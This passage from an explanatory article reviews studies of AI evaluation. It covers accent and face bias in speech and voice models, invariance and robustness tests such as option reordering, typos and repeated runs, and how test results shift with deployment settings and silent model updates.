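The mean gap between Black and white speakers is 5 percentage points here, against 16 in 2020, but this is weak evidence of progress. These speakers read single words inside a fixed phrase, while the 2020 speakers were talking in interviews, where grammar and speed vary much more. Each group also had only four speakers, so one unusual voice could change a group's average a lot. IBM's error rates for Black and white speakers are equal and Amazon's differ by only 2 points, although Scott and colleagues describe the gaps as consistent across systems.

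In a larger comparison, *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems, released between October 2021 and November 2025, on eight sets of recordings. The systems included versions of OpenAI's Whisper, several Meta models and Google's Chirp-3. For each set, the study subtracted the WER for a standard accent from the highest WER for any accent. The standard accent was mainstream US English in all but one set. The average gap ranged from 9 points, for Irish English against southern British English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese-accented English against mainstream US English.

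The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. In one, the Irish set, it widened again with the most recent releases, and the gap for Meta's Omnilingual, the newest system tested, was back at the average for the whole period. The other set consists of scripted recordings by second-language speakers, and even the system that did best on its Vietnamese-accented English had a gap of 10 points.

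This is decent evidence against the idea that bigger models will close the gap on their own, but it doesn't show that nothing has improved. With 16 systems, a correlation must reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the test could miss a moderate decline in the gap. Using the worst of up to 22 accents also makes the gap look larger than a typical speaker would experience. The most dramatic figure, a deterioration of 65 points for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, compares a version of Whisper with a later Meta model built to cover many more languages, so it doesn't show that any one product got worse. Most of the accents belong to people who learned English as a second language, so the study provides little evidence about Black Americans in particular.

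Mojarad and Tang studied African American English and found that larger or better-trained versions of the same model made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of either dialect feature. When error rates fall, the gap between two groups can narrow as a difference but widen as a ratio. For example, if error rates of 35% and 19% fell to 12% and 5%, the difference would shrink from 16 percentage points to 7, while the ratio would rise from 1.8 to 2.4.

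Progress may be slow partly because developers' tests mostly ignore accent. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 evaluations on English test sets in the developers' own technical reports, and only 12 took any account of accent. A developer who never measures an accent will not notice when a new release handles it worse. There are some signs of improvement. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench*, which covers more than 100 African accents of English, found that language models with audio input handled accents better than conventional recognisers, though they struggled with specialised names.

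Everyday recordings are also much harder than most test sets. *Decoding disparities* (2024) tested four systems on conversations between home-care patients and nurses. Amazon's general transcription service was the most accurate, but its average WER was still 59%. Its WER was 86% for utterances of fewer than five words, mainly because it attributed words to the wrong speaker, even when it transcribed them correctly.

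### The same words in different voices

To isolate the second failure, a tester has to use the same words in different voices and check that the model transcribes every voice equally well. Otherwise, a worse answer may result from a transcription error.

Accent seems to matter little when the question has a right answer. Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, gave nine models multiple-choice questions in synthetic speech. With a male voice, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 82% correctly in an American accent, 81% in a British one and 80% in an Indian one. The 2-point gap between the American and Indian accents amounts to eight of the 400 questions. With a female voice, the model did slightly better in the Indian accent than in the American one. Reversing the order of the answer options made more difference than the speaker's accent or gender. However, a speech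 generator produced the accents on instruction, and real accents may be harder for the models.

Open-ended requests leave more room for a voice to affect the answer. In *VIBE*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) played real recordings to 12 models and asked for responses such as hobby suggestions or an assessment of a job candidate. Their score is 0 when every accent group gets the same mix of answers and 100 when the groups have no answers in common. On recordings of 406 second-language speakers, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 22.46 for hobby suggestions and 0.00 for candidate assessments. Only one of the 12 models showed a significant accent effect on the candidate task. In a second set of recordings, with 24 speakers, seven models showed a significant effect on that task, but no score was above 5.1.

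The zero does not prove that the model is safe for hiring. All 406 people read the same short passage, which asks someone to fetch groceries and toys from a shop. A model told to treat that as an interview answer may well give everyone the same verdict, whatever their accent. The hobby result could overstate unfairness, because the score measures whether the suggestions differ, not whether anyone's are worse.

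In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) tested whether the quality of models' responses varied with the speaker's accent. They cloned 12 voices, one male and one female for each of six English accents, and had each voice ask the same 40 questions with and without hesitations. A language model with no information about the voices rated the 2,880 responses from three models for helpfulness on a scale of 1 to 5. Accent had no significant overall effect on the ratings (p = 0.33).

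Direct comparisons between pairs of responses gave a different result. Answers to Eastern European voices won 142 comparisons and lost 192, with the rest tied (p = 0.007). A simple correction for the fact that any of the six accents could have come last raises the p-value to about 0.04. Eighteen human raters, who also did not know the accents, picked the most and least helpful answers from sets of four. They placed answers to Eastern European and Chinese voices significantly below those to US voices, but placed answers to Indian voices highest, so the lower ratings did not extend to all foreign accents.

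Each combination of accent and gender had only one voice, so the effect could come from that voice or from the cloning. The accent gap was also widest in LFM2-Audio, a small model that transcribed poorly, with a WER of 15% for southern British voices, 57% for Eastern European ones and 116% for Indian ones. (WER can exceed 100% because insertions have no upper limit, and this model sometimes answered the question instead of transcribing it.) Its answers to Eastern European voices averaged 0.59 points lower in helpfulness than its answers to southern British ones, and misheard questions could account for some of that difference. Qwen3-Omni, which transcribed all six accents well, had a spread of only 0.14 points.

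Current commercial voice products may use less of the information in a speaker's voice than one would expect. Language Log's *"Voice AI" is really Text AI with a voice overlay* (2026) cites an experiment by Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou on four such products, including OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. When a crying caller insisted that nothing was wrong, the systems ended the call. They might ignore accents too, but the experiment was about emotion and did not test this.

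### One recording with different faces

Some models now transcribe from video, since lip movements help in a noisy room. But video also shows the speaker's appearance, which has nothing to do with how they speak. In *You Have a Face for Radio*, Nachesa, Niculae and Gautam (2026) used lip-sync software to combine each of 150 recordings with each of 500 photographed faces, making 75,000 videos. Because every face was paired with the same recordings, any difference in WER between groups of faces has to come from the picture. The table gives the largest difference between any two groups, in percentage points of WER. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

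| Model | Accent of recording | No noise | Background voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| mWhisper-Flamingo | Indian | 4.05* | 1.71 |
| mWhisper-Flamingo | US | 0.98 | 3.95* |
| mWhisper-Flamingo | UK | 2.27* | 2.84* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Indian | 1.19* | 2.73* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | US | 0.26 | 0.95* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | UK | 0.90 | 1.62* |

The 4.05-point gap is between Indian men's and Asian men's faces in mWhisper-Flamingo, a specialised research model. The model receives only a greyscale crop of the mouth, so beards or a badly placed crop may explain part of the gap. Gemini receives the whole picture, and its largest gap was 2.73 points, between Asian and white men's faces. The effect of the face is real but modest compared with other effects in the same experiment. With background voices, Gemini's WER was 39% on Indian-accented recordings and 24% on US ones, though those recordings also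 differed in wording and quality. Without noise, adding any video raised its WER on the Indian-accented recordings from 7% to 11%.

A face can also change how a model describes a voice. *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation* (2026) paired native speakers' recordings with different faces and found that most closed models reported a foreign accent when an English recording was paired with an Asian face. In Korean, the same models rated competence higher with every kind of face, most of all with white and Black ones, so models do not always mark down speakers shown with Asian faces.

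### Do human listeners do the same?

People have these biases too. Nachesa and colleagues review experiments in which listeners found the same English recording harder to understand when it was shown with an Asian or South Asian face than with a white one, though the effect seemed to disappear in a small study that used video. A controlled experiment reported in Harvard Business Review (2026) found that listeners see speakers with accents as less warm and trustworthy. An employer could reasonably argue that a biased model is no worse than the interviewer it replaces.

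Evaluating that reply requires knowing whether people or the model mark an accent down more, not just that both do. To measure this, people and the model would have to judge the same recordings on the same task and scale. If interviewers rate an accent 0.3 points lower and the model rates it 0.1 points lower, switching to the model helps those speakers, but it hurts them if the figures are reversed.

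For the first failure, mishearing, *Investigating Accent Bias in AI Intelligibility of L2 English Accents* set out to compare how well AI and human experts understand people who speak English as a second language. Experts are a high standard, so a system that does worse than they do might still do no worse than an ordinary listener.

None of the experiments above compared models with human listeners on how accent affects scores and answers. The human raters in Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues' study read the models' answers but never heard the speakers, so their ratings improve the measurement of the models' gap but can't show how large a gap human listeners would have. Lin and colleagues used a human annotator only to check that their software had extracted the right details from each response. It would be fairly cheap to play the same interview answers, in several accents, to experienced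 interviewers and to the model that might replace them, and have both fill in the same score sheet.

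## Changes to an input that should not change the answer

An invariance test alters an input in a way that leaves the right answer fixed, then counts how often the model's output changes. If f is the model, x an original input and x′ its altered version, then over n inputs

flip rate = (number of inputs for which f(x′) differs from f(x)) / n

The tester does not need to know the right answer, only that it is the same for both versions of the input, so the test works on unlabelled text or photographs. But a model can pass by giving the same wrong answer every time, so a flip rate means little without an accuracy figure.

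*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) describes a test in which Phi-3-mini, a small language model, was asked what type of energy a radiator gives off. The options were (A) heat, (B) light, (C) solar and (D) electrical, and the model correctly answered A. The testers then rotated the options so that heat stood at B, C and D in turn. The model still answered A each time, choosing electrical, then solar, then light. A test that used only the original order would have recorded a correct answer.

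In the three rotated versions, the model assigned 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability to heat and the rest to whichever option was at A. It had learned something about the correct answer, but its bias toward the letter A was slightly stronger.

### CheckList

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) borrowed the idea of invariance testing from software engineering. Their method, CheckList, has three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple cases with known answers. For example, a program that detects sentiment should not label "The food is not poor" as negative. An invariance test makes a change that should not change the answer, such as swapping two letters in a tweet. A directional test makes a change whose effect is known. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its score more positive.

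Tests run in November 2019 on the sentiment services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon sold through APIs included invariance and directional tests, which used real tweets to airlines. An invariance test counted as a failure only if the label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1.

| Change or test case | Type | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring letters | Invariance | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% |
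| Add a random link or user name | Invariance | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% |
| Change a place name | Invariance | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Add a negative phrase | Directional | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |
| "The food is not poor" | Minimum functionality | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | Minimum functionality | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% |

Adding a meaningless link changed Amazon's result for a quarter of the tweets. Replacing only a person's name changed up to 15.1% of results, depending on the service.

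These rates overstate how often a customer would have seen an error, because Ribeiro and colleagues published a selection of tests with high failure rates. Ribeiro worked for Microsoft, whose service did best on all the published invariance tests, though the tests are public and anyone can rerun them. The team behind Microsoft's service still found many bugs that its own extensive testing had missed when it spent about five hours with CheckList.

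### Noise in photographs

Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, tested a Google service that labels photographs. They added impulse noise, which sets a percentage of an image's colour values, chosen at random, to the minimum or maximum and looks like scattered salt and pepper. For each of 100 images, they started at 5% noise and added 5 points at a time until none of the service's labels fitted the picture. At 10% noise, for example, the service labelled a picture of a teapot "biology". The labels stopped fitting at 14.25% noise on average, and at no more than 35% for any image.

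Any classifier will fail if enough noise is added, so the useful measure is how much noise it takes. Google's Vision API failed at a level where people could still recognise the objects. The weakness was easy to fix. When Hosseini and colleagues first passed the noisy images through a standard noise filter, the service returned mostly the same labels as for the originals. *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019) described the service as more robust than before, but found that rotating an image could still change its labels.

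Unlike the two studies above, *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson, 2021) compared results across groups of people. It tested software from Amazon, Microsoft and Google that finds faces in a picture, the step before recognising them. The researchers applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and simulated snow, at five levels of severity to 66,662 photographs from four datasets. With the originals, this came to 5,066,312 images. They counted an error when a service found a different number of faces in the corrupted image than in the original.

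One of the datasets, made from videos of paid actors, had labels for skin type and lighting. Error rates on this dataset were 9.7% for darker-skinned people and 8.5% for lighter-skinned people, 9.6% for men and 8.9% for women, and 12.5% in dim light and 7.8% in bright light. Errors rose with age in all four datasets, and in one of them the odds of an error were 31% higher for the oldest group than for the youngest.

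Some of the skin-type gap probably comes from lighting. Calculated from the overall rates, the odds of an error were about 16% higher for darker-skinned people, but the difference was only 9% within bright videos and 3% within dim ones. One would expect this if darker-skinned people appeared more often in the dim videos. The gap between men and women is the reverse of that in *Gender Shades*, which tested a different task. *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (2022), a follow-up that added academic models, again found lower robustness for older and masculine-presenting people.

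These gaps are much smaller than the factors of 10 to 100 that NIST found for false matches. Corruption did more damage in tasks that require more than finding a face. On the actors' videos, Amazon's software misidentified the sex of 9.1% of people in clean images and 21.6% in corrupted ones.

### Reordered options and reworded questions

Early chatbots were very sensitive to how a question was presented. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Meta's Llama-2-70B-chat scored 45 points lower with its worst prompt than with its best. *GYROval* (2026) describes another experiment, in which GPT-4 chose the same answer slot up to 91.67% of the time. Only averaging over all 32 versions of the prompt removed the effect.

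Some of the reported sensitivity to wording came from flawed scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 differently worded templates. One common scoring method uses the option to which the model assigns the highest probability and ignores the model's written answer. Under that method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second language model marked the written answers instead, the standard deviation was about half a point. Human markers largely agreed with the second model.

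Individual answers can change even when the average is stable. The human markers also checked 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The result was the same every time for 86% of the school science questions, but for only 52% of a set of graduate-level ones. This standard is strict, because even a 5% chance of deviating on each template would leave only 0.95^12 = 54% of questions with the same result throughout. Still, a stable average does not help a user who asks a question once, in one wording.

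The best evidence that these weaknesses have shrunk comes from *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026). Ku tested eight reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. Ku used three prompts: a bare question, detailed instructions with an expert persona, and an order to reply with a single letter. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8% with all three. Ku also shuffled the answer options and, separately, asked every question five times.

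| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, shuffled | Questions that switched between right and wrong | Same answer in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.7% | 5 | 92.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 11 | 91.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 98.5% | 7 | 93.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.2% | 64 | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.5% | 308 | 35.3% |

The QwQ row shows why testers should count flips. Its accuracy did not change, because 32 questions went from right to wrong and 32 went from wrong to right. The last row shows why testers also need repeated runs for comparison. The small model switched its answers on 30% of the questions after shuffling, but it also answered 65% of them inconsistently when they were unchanged, so most of the switches were probably due to chance.

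Ku's questions may be too easy to reveal any position preference in the leading models, because a model that has learned the answer will choose it wherever it appears. *Bits or permutations* (2026) reports that when Tamba tried every option order on four commercial models, position effects were detectable only where the model's accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. It also cites an earlier conjecture that order matters when a model's top two or three options are close, as they were for Phi-3-mini on the radiator question.

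The order of answer options still affects some models' scores on harder material. In *Medmarks* (2026), a set of medical tests, shuffling the options changed the scores of some leading models, and usually changed those of smaller models more. The score of xAI's Grok 4 changed more when the options were shuffled than when the tests were rerun with the options in the same order.

On questions of judgement, there is no right answer to limit the effect of option order. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) gave three companies' models arms-control scenarios with two options in random order, about 6,700 times each. A model unaffected by order would pick the second option half the time. GPT picked it 61.8% of the time, Claude 54.7% and Gemini 49.9%. On another set of two-option scenarios, none of the three showed a preference for either position, so the effect depends on the question as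 well as the model.

### Typing errors

Ku varied the instructions but used clean questions, which many real users don't write. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a project led by Meta, damaged or reworded the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost to the most harmful change in each category, averaged over the benchmarks.

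| Model | Typos, spacing, missing words | Extra symbols around the prompt | Added personas or emotional phrases | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Romanou and colleagues conclude that the leading commercial models are about as sensitive as smaller ones. Their table supports this for typing errors, where every model lost between 6 and 10 points, but not for stray symbols, which lowered the smallest Llama's score by more than 20 points and the two commercial models' scores by less than 2.

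The figures also exaggerate the typical loss. Each is the worst result in its category, and the worst of several noisy measurements will look bad even if the changes have no effect. Romanou and colleagues ran each test once, so they could not separate the effect of a change from ordinary variation between runs. On the three most harmful kinds of word-level damage, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 2.8 points on average, and 2.4 when it wrote out its reasoning first. Reasoning made it more accurate but only slightly less sensitive to the damage. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its losses may be smaller at the settings Ku used.

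A loss of 2 or 3 points is modest, but it falls more heavily on people who make more typing errors, such as those who write in a second language or have dyslexia.

### Asking the same question again

The simplest invariance test repeats the same input and checks whether the answer changes. Language models normally choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Even at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most probable word, answers can vary because the computer rounds its calculations slightly differently depending on what else the server is doing.

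Asking a model the same questions several times can show which of its errors are due to chance. GPT-5 got about 28 of the 1,037 questions wrong on the first of its five runs, and taking the majority answer corrected 18 of them. Ku's description of the leading models' mistakes as identical from run to run is therefore wrong for GPT-5.

Inconsistency is a bigger problem for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps with tools such as a web browser. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted 165 research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks, five times each. If p is the share of runs in which an agent completes a given task, its consistency on that task is

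consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1 for consistency. Four successes in five runs score 0.36, and three score only 0.04. An agent that completes every task four times out of five has the same 80% success rate as one that always completes the same 80% of tasks, but only the second has a consistency of 1 and lets its user learn which tasks it can be trusted with.

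Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency in all 15 models, and newer models were not reliably more consistent. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The agents also attempted each task in five other wordings, which imitated hurried users with abbreviations and typing errors. The newest models handled these rewordings modestly better, though many models still did worse when the wording changed.

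This is compatible with Ku's results, because an agent has many more chances to go wrong. If each of 20 steps goes right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the task, the agent succeeds 82% of the time.

Run-to-run variation matters most when the output decides something about a person. *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026) had nine models rate answers to job-interview questions on a five-point scale, for a total of 4,600 ratings. It reports repeat reliability from 0.16 to 0.85, depending on the model. This statistic is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between answers rather than between runs.

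The audit is weak, so the range it reports is less alarming than it sounds. It used only ten answers, all from one collection of model answers, and no human ratings. If the answers were of similar quality, a good rater would give them similar ratings, and the reliability statistic would be low even if the ratings hardly varied between runs. 62% of the combinations of model, question, company and seniority received the same rating every time. The audit's claim that identical answers got ratings two grades apart is based on a comparison of different answers to different questions.

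Its finding that two models disagreed is harder to dismiss. GPT-5.4-pro always rated the answers about conflict and tough feedback "Leaning No Hire", while GPT-5.4-mini always rated them "Leaning Hire". Each model was consistent, but an applicant's result would depend on which one the employer used.

### The worst case

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to cause an error, although a person would still recognise the original content. Average accuracy does not measure how well a model resists such inputs, since an attacker needs only one that works. For example, a model that fails on exactly one of 1,000 acceptable wordings of every question has an average accuracy of 99.9%, but its accuracy is zero if a question counts as correct only when the model gets every wording right.

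The worst case is at least as bad as the results from ordinary rewording. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes a benchmark on which even strong open models did much worse on the least favourable wording of a request, and it was often impossible to predict which wording that would be. Romanou and colleagues found that pairs of harmless-looking changes lowered the accuracy of a small Qwen model by up to about 45%. Neither result came from a search for the most damaging wording, so a deliberate search could find worse.

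Any measurement of how well a model resists attack depends on what the testers assumed an attacker could know and do, which Owotogbe and colleagues call the threat model. A low success rate for attackers who can only send text to an API is weak evidence that the model would resist attackers who have its weights.

### When a changed answer is not an error

Romanou and colleagues decided that a change should not matter if the correct answer stays the same and no information needed to find it is lost. A language model checked samples of every kind of change against this rule, and three experts checked the riskiest kinds, such as deleting short words. They judged that 99.8% of cases kept all the crucial information.

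Such a rule has to be applied to each task separately, because an edit that doesn't affect the correct answer in one task can change it in another. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested models that decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Replacing "Donald Trump" with another name in both questions should not change the model's answer. But if the questions are duplicates and a tester replaces the name in only one, they are no longer duplicates and the answer should change.

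With photographs, it is hard to know when a change has removed the information needed for the answer. A severe blur can remove a face, and a detector that then finds nothing is behaving correctly. Dooley and colleagues counted every such case as an error because they compared the software's output with its own output on the clean image, not with what a person could still see. This probably inflates the overall error rates, and it could also distort the gaps between groups if the same blur hides some faces sooner than others.

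Open-ended questions are even harder to test, because some changes to the answer could be improvements. Someone who asks about a medicine in hurried, misspelt English may be better served by a short answer in plain words, but the recommended dose should stay the same. The tester therefore has to decide in advance which part of the answer must not change, and score only that part.

The order of options can carry information. A person who asks "should I take the job or stay where I am?" may have put the preferred option first. In the arms-control scenarios, the order was random and carried no information, so GPT's tendency to choose the second option was an error, even though neither option was the right answer.

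When people disagree about whether a change should affect the answer, a tester can show each version of the input to a separate group of qualified people. If two groups of doctors see different wordings of a patient's message and give different advice, the wording probably carried information, and the model may have been right to respond to it. This check is limited because the doctors may share the model's bias.

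## New settings and silent updates: whether a test result stays true

Anyone who relies on a test result reasons from "the model passed the test" to "the model works in use". That step assumes that the setting resembles the test, and that the model giving the answers is still the one the testers examined. Write A(f, P) for the accuracy of model f on data from setting P. If testers measured model f on test data P, and people now use model g in setting Q, then

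A(g, Q) − A(f, P) = [A(f, Q) − A(f, P)] + [A(g, Q) − A(f, Q)]

The difference between a model's test score and its score in use combines the effect of the new setting with the effect of any change to the model. Suppose a model scores 95% on its test but would score 88% in a busy clinic, and an update then raises the clinic score to 91%. The resulting 4-point shortfall combines a 7-point loss from the setting with a 3-point gain from the update. A change in a fairness metric can be split the same way.

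### Equal scores, different models

Developers usually test a model on held-out data, which are examples they set aside at random from the same collection as the training data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), mostly Google researchers, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many different models with equally good held-out scores. The process doesn't favor any of these models over the others, even if only some of them would work in a new setting, so a good held-out score doesn't show that a model will work there.

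One example is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model, each infected person infects β others a day at first and stays infectious for D days, so early cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D a day. Early case counts reveal this rate but not β or D separately. The rate is 0.2 if β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also if β is 0.7 and D is 2. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but the first predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at once at the peak, and the second predicts less than 5%.

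Neural networks have the same problem on a larger scale. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier with the same data and code, changing only the seed for the random numbers used in training. On ordinary photographs the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was almost useless for predicting its accuracy on pixelated ones. Copies of a much larger classifier, trained on far more images, were more accurate but still varied, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 on low-contrast ones.

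Underspecification is a different fault from misleading training data. If doctors draw ink around suspicious moles before photographing them, any model trained on the photographs will tend to rely on the ink, and every copy will share the defect. With underspecification, the copies differ, so a test of one is weak evidence about the next, even when the developer makes no deliberate changes.

Fairness can depend on the seed too. Using different seeds, D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, an early Google language model, to identify whom a pronoun refers to. All of them scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The researchers then measured how closely each version's tendency to link professions with "he" or "she" matched the real share of women in those jobs. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

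The study's evidence on skin colour is weaker. Ten copies of a model for diagnosing skin conditions varied more in accuracy on one of four skin types than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03), but with four such tests, at least one result that low would occur by chance about 11% of the time. The study's advice that developers test directly for each property they need is still sound, because the held-out score may not depend on that property.

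### Google's eye screening in Thailand

D'Amour and colleagues also tested ten copies of a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The copies' accuracy varied more on pictures from a type of camera they hadn't been trained on than on the standard test (p = 0.007). By then, Google was trying such a system in Thailand, which had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses there photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away for grading, which could take ten weeks. The system was designed to give a result in under ten minutes.

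The system had already done well on Thai patients. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared it with human graders on 25,326 images from the national screening programme. But all the images were "gradable", meaning clear enough to judge, so the comparison could not show what would happen with unclear ones.

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched nurses use the system in 11 clinics and interviewed them. They found that the clinics could not always produce images of the quality the system required. Nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Patients with rejected images had to see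 a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections added delays because the system graded images on remote computers. One nurse reported screening only ten patients in the first two hours.

Rejecting a poor image is safer than guessing, and the study did not find that the system misread the images it accepted. But an accuracy figure based only on accepted images leaves out the rejected ones. If a system rejects 21% of images and grades 95% of the rest correctly, only 75% of all images get a correct answer. Rejections were also hardest on patients who had no car or could not easily take time off work.

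Some of this was easy to fix. Beede (2020) reports in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the team stopped automatically referring every patient whose image was rejected. Instead, eye specialists reviewed the image with the patient's medical records and decided whether the patient needed to travel.

Later field studies support the system's accuracy. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* followed 7,651 patients in the Thai programme between December 2018 and March 2020, with specialists checking every image for safety. The system was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, randomly sampled 4,537 patients from more than 600,000 whom Google's system had screened. The system caught 97.0% of cases that were severe or worse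 and correctly graded 96.4% of the other patients as below that level. It graded the severe cases it missed as moderate, so it passed none of them as healthy. Google employees co-wrote the study, but randomly sampling patients from real use is a much better design than testing on selected images.

Unreadable images are still a problem where equipment is basic. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* cites a drop of about 20% in the proportion of gradable images when field workers use handheld cameras without dilating the pupil. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* (2026) notes that most studies of AI eye screening still measure diagnostic accuracy, and that few are trials of whether patients do better.

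Chatbots can similarly be less accurate with real users than in tests that leave users out. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes an experiment in which chatbots identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the lab. Volunteers who asked the chatbots for help did worse than people who used Google, because of how the volunteers phrased their questions.

### Updates between 2020 and 2022

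The model can also change while the setting stays the same. For *HAPI*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022) sent the same inputs to commercial APIs from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and others at intervals between 2020 and 2022, and collected 1,761,417 predictions. Performance changed in more than 60% of the 63 combinations of API and dataset they studied. Some services, such as those that read emotions from faces, hardly changed.

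Much of the change did not show up in average accuracy. About 10% of the labels that Amazon's sentiment service gave to a set of film reviews changed, while its accuracy fell by only about 1 point. With two possible labels, every change either corrects an error or creates one, so the updates must have corrected about 4.5% of the labels and introduced errors in about 5.5%. A customer whose product depended on the newly wrong labels would have seen it break for no visible reason.

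On 2,000 recordings of spoken digits, the accuracy of Google's speech recognition rose from 30% in 2020 to 54% in 2021, but its accuracy gap between accents also widened. Over the same period, Microsoft's accuracy fell from 83% to 81%, while its confidence scores for unchanged transcripts rose by 32 points. If a customer sent every transcript with a confidence score below 90% to a human checker, the checker would receive fewer transcripts after an update like Microsoft's, even though more transcripts were wrong overall.

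### A fairness audit repeated after a year

Many language model providers now offer dated versions that are meant to stay fixed. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested whether a fairness audit of such a model still holds a year later. Facchini asked models to act as a venture capitalist, decide whether to fund a start-up, and name an amount in euros. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name, pronouns and university changed.

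The design combined two sexes, six origins, three names for each combination of sex and origin, elite or non-elite education, and three university countries, which makes 216 founders. Each model judged every founder 25 times per pitch, for a total of 5,400 calls. Facchini tested four models in September 2025 and six in September 2026, then tested the same six on six pitches in October 2026, with one Google model replaced by a newer version. In total, the tests made 248,400 calls to models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic.

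Only one of the four models from 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name and by the same route a year later. The table gives its results as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average amounts divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect.

| Effect on the amount, GPT-4.1 | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
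| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name, against white American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese university, against US | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British university, against US | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The prompts were byte-for-byte identical, so the test itself did not cause the differences. A joint test of nine effects suggests that the overall pattern changed (p = 0.005), but no single change was significant once Facchini allowed for the small number of names and the multiple tests. For example, the smaller premium for an elite university could be due to chance.

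Even the joint result is less secure than it looks. Facchini tested the single effects with a bootstrap, a resampling method that suits a study with only 36 names. But the joint test's p-value matches the ordinary formula, which tends to give values that are too low with so few names. The 2025 responses also include no record of which model produced them, so the comparison relies on the code that made the calls.

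Results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 are separate evidence that a model can change while its name stays the same. Its elite premium rose from about €37,000 to €71,000 in five weeks. The corrected p-value is 0.009, or about 0.045 after a further correction for comparing five models. Facchini repeated each run only once and so could not tell a lasting change from ordinary variation between runs. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek's newer model and Mistral's showed no significant change over the same five weeks.

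### What carried over to the successors

All 16 runs on the original pitch favoured founders from elite universities. Across the six pitches, the elite-university premium was positive in 35 of 36 model-pitch combinations and statistically significant in 33. Facchini does not call this premium unfair, because education is not a protected attribute and may predict success. The audit needed an effect large enough to track over time.

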